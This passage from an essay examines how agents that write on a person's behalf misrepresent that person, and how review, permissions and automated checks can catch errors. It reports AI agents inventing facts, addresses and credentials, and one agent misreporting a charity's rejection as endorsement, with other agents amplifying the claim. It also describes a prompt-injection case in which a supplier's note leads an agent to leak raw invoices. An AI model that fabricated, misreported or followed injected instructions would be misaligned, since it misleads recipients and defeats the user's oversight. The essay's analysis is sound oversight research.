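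DeLLM deletes the messages it finds, but Ohrimenko notes that it could first show them to the user, with the reason for each. When an agent speaks for a user, this list is the valuable part, because software can't delete the acceptance from Priya's inbox but can show the user that Priya, the treasurer and the working group all received messages based on the same old note.

The list is useful only if the agent writes from a small part of its memory at a time. Habermolt gives the agent the user's whole profile for every opinion, so by this definition every opinion depends on the whole profile, and correcting any part of it would flag every opinion. Splitting the profile into entries wouldn't help unless the agent also stopped reading all of them. DeLLM retrieves at most five earlier messages per reply. If a personal agent with 200 entries did the same for its 1,040 statements a year, each entry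 would have shaped at most 26 of them on average, which a user could look through in one sitting. Supplying less can lower accuracy, though. On one test of short conversations, accuracy fell from 84% to 79% with one model and from 76% to 69% with another, but it rose on a test with longer facts.

Links between a statement and what it depends on can also be missing. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied entries that were true when the agent wrote them but later became misleading, like last year's price list. Their simulated agents checked that software and other items were sound before publishing them. An item might depend on a second item, which depended on a security key. If someone later revoked the key, the agent's note that the first item had passed its check was out of date, but the note didn't mention the key. Agents with ordinary memory published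 62% of the items that had gone bad in this way. Tether, a system that records what each conclusion depends on and withdraws the conclusion if any of its supports fails, cut this to 0.3%.

That result depended on the user stating the connection in the same session as the check. When the connection came up in a separate session, Tether's figure rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Personal agents will mostly face this harder case, since people seldom explain what an opinion depends on when they give it. Someone who says in January that they have time for a committee, and in June that they are expecting a baby, may never tell the agent that the two are related.

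Some agents learn general rules from their own work. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that deleting a faulty rule leaves the records of everything the agent did under it, and the agent may derive the same rule from those records again. For example, an agent that has accepted six invitations because of one bad note has six records suggesting that its user says yes. Their alternative keeps the records, but works out new guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterwards. This method beat stored rules in all nine combinations of model and test, although the tests were household, shopping and science simulations. The old records can also still mislead the agent.

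This kind of tracing is rare. *Always-On Agents* found that 153 of the 435 works it surveyed dealt with where stored information came from, but mostly through logs written once for accountability. Coverage was thinnest for memories that the agent condenses into summaries, where a claim's origin is easiest to lose.

### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

An agent can also do damage without making a false statement. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

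The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which tested whether a better prompt helps people judge requests. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four prompts. The most detailed prompt quoted the restriction, showed the file's history and stated the combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The volunteer had to decide whether that was allowed.

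| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the restriction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

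Showing the exact action cut approvals of forbidden requests by about 12 percentage points, and adding the restriction and the log cut them by about another 11. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. The adjusted reduction compared with the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where users most need help, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either prompt. They also took twice as long as with a short description. Half of the requests were bad, so volunteers had far more reason to stay alert than someone approving routine mail.

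The system behind the prompt found violations better than the volunteers did. It records each action and tracks which file came from which, and it flagged 107 of 120 forbidden requests. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 48 when the team removed the links between files and their sources. It also needs a complete record of what the agent did, and it caught 51 of the 80 when parts of that record were missing. Blocking whatever the system flagged or couldn't assess reduced completed violations from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another, but each agent also finished four fewer legitimate tasks.

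Tracking sources works better for information that travels in files than for promises. Suppose an agent tells three clients, in three accurate and permitted emails, that the user could deliver their job by Friday. All three accept, but the user has time for only one. No text passed from one email to another, so a system that tracks sources would miss the conflict. To detect it, the system would need a list of the user's commitments and some idea of how long each takes. Separate messages can also reveal a secret when combined. A user who hasn't announced that they are leaving a job might let the agent tell one client that they will have a new contact from March and decline another client's invitation for April, without considering that the two clients know each other and could work out that the user is leaving.

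### Evidence from agents at work

The clearest real case of accumulation comes from the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents with their own computers and internet access pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models from 2025 tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

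Some of the emails promoted a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and it declined twice. One agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". This misreading entered a shared record, and over tens of emails each agent that received it added to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had understood the rejection it received, and its memory contained both the rejection and the claim of social proof, but it still wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

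When the agents later promoted a puzzle game, they had no such misreading to repeat. Most of them wrote accurate emails at first, but after five to ten they began to invent details, such as teachers who used the game in class. If that pattern is common, the error rate e in the formula rises with the number of messages, and a user who checks only the first few will have checked the ones least likely to contain errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only accurate emails, but it sent just seven. The agents were also promoting their own projects, which gives more reason to exaggerate than answering a colleague does, and newer models may behave better.

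The journalist Evan Ratliff had a similar experience with HurumoAI, a start-up staffed almost entirely by AI agents. The agent acting as chief executive invented a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment, according to R&D World, a trade publication. Anything an agent made up stayed in its memory, and it later recalled it as true. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what the agents said was made up. His estimate is one person's impression, and it concerns reports to a boss who had learned to discount them.

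False statements piled up in both cases, but neither account identifies a recipient who lost anything by relying on them. Neither group of agents was speaking for a person whose views they could get wrong. Reports about personal agents mostly concern a single event, such as Stanton's email or the alleged message to the FBI that Hindustan Times covered. Press coverage would tend to miss accumulated harm even if it were common, because the small errors involved reach different people, who can't see the errors sent to others. Only the user could notice the pattern, and they would have to read the messages to do so. Nobody appears to have published a study that follows people's agents for several months and asks the users which statements they would have refused to make.

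## Deciding which statements a person should check

A user can't read everything a busy agent writes, and careless reading achieves little. The problem is choosing the statements where a person's attention helps most.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a statement is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the statement misrepresents the user, d is the chance that the user notices if it does, L is the loss they avoid by noticing, and c is the burden of checking, including the interruption. L is largest before the agent sends the message.

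Suppose 2% of an agent's messages misrepresent the user, and each of these does harm 500 times as great as the burden of checking one message. If the user catches 17% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, the expected benefit of checking a message is 0.02 × 0.17 × 500 = 1.7 times the burden, so checking is worthwhile. At 5%, the testers' rate after 50 or more prompts, the benefit is only 0.5 times the burden, and the user would do better not to check. The break-even catch rate is 10%.

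Those figures describe an average message, but p and L vary widely between messages. The values below are invented.

| Statement | p | L | Value of a look at d = 17% | At d = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms a meeting time from the calendar | 1% | 20 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Average message | 2% | 500 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Quotes a price to a client | 3% | 1,000 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Accepts a job the user has never discussed | 30% | 500 | 25.5 | 7.5 |

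Even a tired user should look at the last two, and even a fresh one can skip the first.

Each prompt may also make the user less careful with later ones, which the rule leaves out. Suppose a user reviews ten average messages while fresh. The reviews are worth 17 and cost 10. If 50 trivial prompts come first and lower the catch rate to 5%, the same ten reviews are worth 5 and still cost 10, and the trivial prompts cost another 50. Asking about everything then leaves the user worse off than asking about nothing. Some people respond by switching prompts off, which reduces d to zero for every message. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who did this and accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session.

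Turan (2026) simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, reliability fell by two percentage points per review, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer could handle 25 actions before tiring, the safest policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when every action was reviewed. The safest policy also sent only some actions for review when the reviewer tired sooner or later.

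This pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan didn't fit the curve to data from real people. The simulation shows that extra review can do harm if attention declines in roughly this way, but designers can't use it to determine how many prompts are too many.

### From Horvitz's calendar assistant to agents that ask

In the 1950s and 1960s, statisticians and decision theorists worked out how to value information before a decision, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) recounts. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype of an email assistant. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

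LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If g is the probability that the user wants the action, then

expected utility of acting = g × u(act, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(act, unwanted)

where u is the value of each outcome. Doing nothing and asking have similar formulas. As g rises, the best choice usually changes from doing nothing to asking at one threshold, and from asking to acting at another.

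The thresholds depend on how much harm a wrong guess does. Suppose asking counts as 1 unit of harm and an unwanted calendar window, which the user has to close, counts as 2. LookOut should then act without asking once g passes 50%. If an unwanted email counts as 500, the agent should ask unless g is above 99.8%, assuming the user always answers correctly. If the user notices only a share d of unwanted messages, asking is worthwhile when (1 − g) × d × 500 > 1, which is the review rule with p = 1 − g. The threshold for sending without asking falls to 98.8% when d is 17%, and to 96% when d is 5%. An agent whose user barely reads its questions should therefore ask less often, although it is better to find a question that the user will read.

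Horvitz also treated the user's attention as varying during the day. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on another task, so the threshold for acting should rise. LookOut also timed its offers of help, because people wanted more time to read long messages before accepting. It could learn each user's habits and wait accordingly.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to language models in *Value of Information*. Their agent imagines the possible answers to a question and estimates how much each one would improve its final action. It asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking. "Do you want to chair the committee?" passes this test because the answer changes the reply to Priya. The agent wouldn't ask a question whose answer leaves the reply unchanged, however uncertain it is about the answer.

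Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers chose the penalty for each question and the value of each correct answer, for example 1 for naming an animal and 10 for a diagnosis. For a real user's email, someone would have to estimate how much harm a mistake would do, and the agent would have to estimate its own uncertainty reliably.

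An agent can guess more freely when the user can still correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by estimating the chance of a correction from the agent's own uncertainty, and leaves out the possibility of correction when the agent's action ends the exchange. Sending an email resembles an action that ends the exchange, whereas showing the user a draft leaves room for correction. With the same doubt about what the user wants, an agent can therefore be justified in drafting an email without asking, but not in sending it without asking.

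These methods mostly consider one decision at a time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied tasks with many steps, where an early mistake spoils the later ones. Their model places checks to minimise the expected total time, including the time to confirm, find the mistake, correct it and redo the work. In a study with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. If an agent wrongly decides at the first step that the user wants to chair the committee, an early check stops it before it looks up the handover dates and attaches the minutes. But the model assumes that people can redo faulty work, so it doesn't justify skipping the check just before an email is sent.

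A person with several agents also has to divide their attention among them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for missing information, ask the user or continue with other work. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the user's records, and a search finds it 80% of the time when it is there, the first search has a 40% chance of success, the second 13% and the third 3%.

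Wang and colleagues prove that ranking questions by each agent's situation alone cannot always give the best order, because the value of answering one question depends on which others are waiting. An agent with other work may also do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

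The model treats the user's answers and the results of successful searches as correct. That is reasonable for a delivery date in an order history. But if an agent searches for the user's views on committee work and finds a two-year-old note, the search looks successful and the agent never asks the user.

### Five ways to choose

In practice, products and users rely on simpler methods instead of calculating p, d and L for every email. Each method substitutes for part of the calculation.

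| Method | What it relies on | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing rules | The user's guess about the risk of a whole category | Unforeseen cases, and rules that only postpone the decision |
| Asking before irreversible acts | The size of the loss | Busy accounts, where every email qualifies |
| Ranking by risk | An estimate of p × L for each statement | Mistakes that look safe |
| Random audits | Chance alone | Rare errors, which take many audits to find |
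| Automated check | Records to compare the statement with | Errors and gaps in those records |

Standing rules seem to require the least effort, since one decision can cover hundreds of messages. Yan's August 2026 experiment tested this with the simulated day described earlier. A third group, in addition to the people who decided every action and those helped by a model, first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

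People who set rules blocked the smallest share of actions that went beyond the assigned tasks, about 40%, compared with 59.6% for people who decided every action and 53.9% for those helped by the model. Only the difference between the rule-setters and the people who decided every action was statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Of the 140 rules, 16 were "never", 10 were "allow" and the other 114 were "ask", which left the decision for later. Across the group, "ask" rules turned 199 of the 245 unrequested actions into prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. "Allow" rules let through another 15, and "never" rules blocked 31. Participants also approved 24 of 56 prompted actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a user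 is protected.

The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. But no action involving private information had been requested, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything needed. Still, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private information, which was reasonable because they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule. The result was similar without the late recruits, although that left only 16 rule-setters.

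A rule saves the user's attention only if it settles some cases without asking them. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one recipient while asking about new ones. When an agent speaks for a user, rules about content would probably help more than rules about recipients. "Never accept a new role for me" and "never quote a price that isn't on the current list" cover the cases where losses could be large, and the agent could still confirm meetings with the same people.

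Asking only before irreversible acts is the easiest method to explain, and some users have adopted it themselves. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. One user had a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", but others complained about repeated requests. One wanted the computer to stop asking permission for things they had already told the agent to do. Another ran the agent on a machine where the approval prompts never appeared on screen.

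Ma and colleagues distinguish between a gate, which the user sets up once, and a request, which the user has to answer while the agent is working. They argue that people find gates easy and requests burdensome. But a gate on outgoing mail is easy only at low volume, because the user has to approve or reject every message that reaches it. This takes almost no effort if the agent drafts five emails a week, but at 50 a day the user faces a stream of requests.

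The posts suggest that supervision is a burden. In the 1,914 posts mainly about the effort of watching and managing the agent, users described what mattered to them as fulfilled only 29.4% of the time, compared with 67.7% in posts about whether the agent got the task done. Both figures depend on a language model's coding of the posts, and people with complaints may post more often. The quotation about sending shows that the arrangement exists, but not how common it is or whether its users catch errors.

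*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people want an agent to ask before it sends a message for them. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks, including emailing a professor, finding a deadline and checking which file to submit for a grade. After each task, they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, from 1 to 5. The email averaged 4.65, and no other task exceeded 2.85. Trust was also lowest for the email, at 3.10.

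All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without a preview or confirmation, although most thought the text was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the message but still thought it should have stopped first, in case there was something to add or leave out. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which is regret that the agent acted without authority rather than that it did the work badly. Stanton's complaint about Instinct is a real-world example.

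The researchers had rated the file check as the higher-stakes task, yet students felt much less need to approve it. The researchers suggest that people care most when an act is both irreversible and visible to others. The tasks are hard to compare, though, because the agent sent the email itself but only identified the file and left the student to submit it. The email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the distrust may have been about quality. Wanting to be asked is also different from checking well, since Yan's participants chose "ask" and then approved most of what the assistant proposed.

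Ranking statements by risk makes better use of a user's limited attention if the ranking is good. Habermolt's weekly email is a simple version of this. With perfect ranking, 52 checks would do as much good as reading all 1,040 statements in the earlier example. But a user who reads only the risky-looking messages never learns about errors in the others.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, address this by adding random spot checks. Their simplest method works as follows:

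1. The system gives each output a confidence score.
2. If the score is below a threshold, a person reviews the output.
3. If the score is above the threshold, a person reviews it with a small fixed probability, such as 5%.
4. If a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, because each error found this way stands for about 20 that nobody saw. If an ordinary review finds one, the threshold falls slightly.

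Over time, the share of errors that nobody reviews settles near a target chosen in advance, even if the confidence scores are poor. Poor scores do lead to more reviews. But the guarantee is weak when there are few errors. For an agent that makes 52 errors a year, with 5% spot checks, the bound allows the share to miss its target by more than 38 percentage points. A company with thousands of users could pool their results, but a single user would have to wait too long for the share to settle.

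Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the reviewer corrects every error they see. If the system directs the reviewer to 90% of the errors, but they don't read carefully and catch only a third of those, 70% of all errors still get through.

Purely random audits are better for measuring a problem than for fixing it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if 25% of items fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The formula is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the failure rate and n is the number of audits. If 5% of an agent's statements are wrong, a 99% chance takes 90 audits, or about 275 if the user notices only a third of the errors. Ordinary software should draw the sample, because AI agents' random choices are unreliable. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026)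 reports experiments on this, including some in which agents were told to pick about 1% of requests at random for human review.

Audits measure p, and planted errors can measure d. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests putting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. A mail app could occasionally show a fake draft that it cannot send, and prompt the user less often if they approve it. Planting errors would also make errors more common, which might keep people alert. But each fake draft takes time to review, and users may resent the test.

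### When an automated check should replace the person

The case against human review is strong. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most of its testers approved, without using any of the user's attention. In Yan's experiment, a model that screened actions referred all seven unrequested ones to users, who approved them 46% of the time. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven.

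It would also have stopped three of the 11 actions the tasks required, whereas 96.9% of the required actions went ahead when people decided on the flagged ones. The comparison also depends on what counts as an error. As with the call to the airport, some people may have wanted actions that the task didn't require, and there is no outside standard for judging them wrong.

This problem is worse for statements than for commands. A command that would delete someone's work is dangerous whoever runs it, so Anthropic could score each refusal against a known right answer. But whether "I'd be happy to chair the committee" is right depends on the user. A model can only compare the sentence with its record of the user, such as their instructions, old emails and stored notes, so it would miss an error that comes from that record, like the model behind Habermolt's weekly email.

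An automated check can still leave fewer errors than a tired reviewer, even if it can't detect half of them. Suppose 2% of messages contain an error, and half of these errors conflict with a record while the other half misstate a view that no record contains. If an automated check catches 89% of the first kind and none of the second, 1.11% of messages still contain an error. A person who catches 5% of both kinds leaves errors in 1.9% of messages, and one who catches 17% leaves them in 1.66%. The error rate and the even split are invented. The catch rates come from checks of commands and may not carry over to email.

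A person has less reason to read every message once the software has removed most of the errors it can find. With p at 1.11% and the catch rate at 17%, a look at an average message is worth 0.94, slightly less than the effort it takes. But if the software can also pick out the tenth of messages that state a view or make a commitment without support in the user's records, and this tenth contains all the errors it has no way to detect, the chance of such an error in those messages is 10% and a look is worth 8.5. Software that can't check whether a statement is true of the user can therefore still be useful if it can flag statements that the records don't support.

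The two sides of the argument therefore apply to different statements.

| Statement | What can settle whether it is right | Who should check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The meeting is at three" | The calendar | Software |
| "The job costs $5,200" | The current price list | Software, with the user checking unusual quotes |
| A reply copied to a mailing list | The user's instructions, if they cover it | Software, which asks if they don't |
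| "I'd be happy to chair the committee" | The user, unless they have said so recently | The user |
| An opinion on a subject the user has never discussed | Nothing yet | The user, before the agent drafts anything |

A model with years of someone's email could plausibly predict their routine preferences, such as which meetings they decline, more reliably than they would check a draft when tired. This is less plausible for new commitments, because past behaviour is a poor guide to them and a wrong prediction would look as well supported as a right one. Nobody appears to have compared how well models and users spot misrepresentations in the users' own email. Users may be much better at this than at judging shell commands, but that too is an assumption.

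Software can also misclassify a commitment as routine, and then the user never sees it. Checking a small random sample of the messages it passed would show whether this happens often, but would prevent little of the harm.

### What review gives besides caught errors

The review rule counts only the loss from the message under review, but a correction can also prevent later errors. If F is the future loss it prevents, the rule becomes

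p × d × (L + F) > c

At a 5% catch rate, checking an average message gives only half the benefit needed to break even. If each caught error leads to a correction that prevents one more error of the same size, F is 500 and the check breaks even. A correction to a memory entry that affects dozens of messages is worth far more. This favours checking early, when a new agent has the most to learn and a wrong entry could affect the most future messages. It also favours interfaces such as AgentClick's, which save corrections to the agent's memory.

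An agent may also learn preferences the user doesn't have if it treats every click on "approve" as agreement. LookOut could learn from its users' behaviour because opening a calendar is good evidence that someone wants a calendar. A click on "approve" is weaker evidence that someone agrees with a statement. An agent should therefore learn more from edits and explicit answers than from approvals, especially quick ones.

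Review can also help users find out what they think. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a chat panel beside a working agent that lists decisions the agent has made without instructions from the user. Sixteen people used an agent with and without Sidecar to build a web app or make a video. With it, they noticed decisions their instructions had left open and considered alternatives they said they wouldn't have thought of alone. Sidecar also increased their mental workload, particularly when its suggestions were about steps too far ahead.

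The study concerned apps and videos, and noticing a gap differs from catching a false statement. Still, an agent replying to Priya makes a similar hidden decision when it assumes that the user wants the job. If the interface displays that assumption, the user may realise that they haven't decided and take a day to think about it. Most measures of an agent's performance would count that day as a delay, but Priya would get an answer the user meant.
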